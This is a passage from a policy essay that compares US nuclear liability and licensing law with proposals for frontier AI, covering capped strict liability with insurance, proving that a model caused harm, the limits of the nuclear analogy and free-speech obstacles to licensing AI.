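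The developer's liability to outsiders for such an event would be strict, exclusive and capped. Strict liability means victims would not have to prove carelessness. Exclusive liability means they could claim only against the developer, which reduces litigation and the total risk insurers face. The 1957 Act did this less directly, by leaving suppliers open to lawsuits but covering their losses. Under Trout's plan, developers would also have to carry insurance up to the cap.

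Trout argues that insurance would correct a bias in who builds AI. The companies that race ahead are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, and a premium makes them pay for it now instead of dismissing it as an uncertain future loss. The cap keeps that premium affordable. Trout thinks a cap far above about $200 billion would probably make companies do less rather than take more care.

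A liability cap can leave victims better off if it is backed by insurance that will actually pay. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets causes $1 trillion of damage. If it had unlimited liability but no insurance, victims could recover at most 5 per cent of their losses. With $200 billion of compulsory cover, they would recover 20 per cent.

However, someone would have to provide that coverage. The American nuclear system can raise only about $16.3 billion for one accident. If the accord's six companies split a $200 billion bill equally, each would owe about $33 billion. Trout expects insurers to pool their resources and wants the government to deal with risks that nobody can insure. Government involvement would raise the old question of how much taxpayers should pay to support a private industry.

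Trout also expects insurers to inspect developers, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules. The nuclear record partly supports this, since insurers called for strict safety review in 1955. But some of Trout's best evidence comes from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own inspection body. When a utility ignored its warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the NRC, which led to the dismissal of the utility's two top executives. Utilities founded the institute after Three Mile Island, so its success is weaker evidence of what an industry would do before its first disaster.

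### Proving that a model caused the harm

Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove fault, but they must still show that the model caused their loss. Radiation victims already face this problem when they try to show that radiation caused their cancer, and victims of AI could face a different form of it when a person uses a model to do harm.

Suppose a model increases an attacker's chance of success from 6 to 10 per cent. Across many such attacks, four in ten successes would not have happened without the model. American civil courts usually ask whether something more likely than not caused the harm, so victims could lose every case even though the model was responsible for 40 per cent of the damage. If the chance rose from 4 to 10 per cent instead, the model's share would be 60 per cent and victims could win every case. A small change in an estimate that nobody can make precisely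 would therefore determine whether victims were compensated.

Trout's short paper does not discuss this problem. *Catastrophic Liability* notes that nuclear law holds operators responsible for the consequences of inadequate security. That rule could help if someone stole a poorly guarded model from its developer, but it would help less if a customer combined several companies' models or changed one after its release. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) adds that insurers and claimants may disagree about what counts as an AI incident and how much cover each kind needs. Its example of international nuclear insurance, under the Paris Convention, totals at least €1.5 billion in three layers, far below Trout's figure.

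The causation objection is weakest when a model acts directly. If an agent breaks into a computer system, the developer's logs and the victim's records may show exactly what it did. Congress could require developers to keep those logs, or let victims recover a share of their losses equal to the model's estimated contribution. Neither would help much if nobody discovered that the attacker had used a model.

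### How well the comparison holds

*Catastrophic Liability* calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. The best reason to take the parallel seriously is that both industries could cause more damage than a company can pay for, so lawsuits and the fear of losses give too little protection. Both also require large investments, so a regulator can find the companies involved. And the AEC showed that reviewers can improve a design without knowing the probability of disaster, as they did with the containment at Piqua.

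Critics answer that nuclear weapons involve central control, physical limits and distinct catastrophic events, none of which applies to AI. *Catastrophic Liability* replies that its comparison is with civilian power stations. This answers the point about central control, since many private companies own reactors, but it does not fully answer the other two. A reactor stays in one place, and people nearby can usually tell when it has had a serious accident, whereas an AI model can run in thousands of places and the harm may build up before anyone connects the cases.

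AI also changes faster than reactors did. The AEC took more than five years to turn its first draft of general design criteria into a binding rule. By Amodei's account, AI models took four years to go from barely writing usable code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A licence that took eighteen months could arrive after the developer had replaced the model. Faster reviews would reduce this problem, but the Safeguards Committee's experience suggests that new designs often need more expert attention.

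The widespread use of AI both helps and hinders regulators. They have far more evidence about everyday failures than the AEC had when it received the first applications for power plants. But each more capable model may fail in new ways, just as 1,000-megawatt plants raised problems that experience with 200-megawatt plants had not settled. Justice Douglas feared that the money already spent on one reactor would make it hard to refuse a licence. Regulators would face much stronger pressure not to withdraw a model that millions of people use at work, although they could still restrict its riskiest uses or hold back the next version.

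A future AI law may owe more to public pressure than the 1954 Act did. Congress required reactor licences without much popular demand, but Stanton quotes an expert who thinks voters in the 2026 midterm elections showed that they were "unhappy about AI".

AI licensing faces a free-speech obstacle that reactor licensing never did. The First Amendment makes it hard for the government to require permission before someone publishes, and courts have sometimes treated software as speech. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled against export licences for encryption source code, although the full court later withdrew the decision and never replaced it. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The law is unsettled, and a developer that publishes its model's weights would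 have a better free-speech argument than one that sells access to an agent.

A licensing law would be easier to defend if it regulated what a system does, such as breaking into computers, and not the opinions it expresses. Amodei's limit of four dangers would bring a law closer to this, though a test for biological weapons would still have to judge some of the information a model gives. Judges are also suspicious of licensing rules that give officials wide discretion over speech. Congress might therefore have to give an AI regulator narrower instructions than the AEC's undefined "reasonable assurance", even though nobody can list all the ways a new model might fail.
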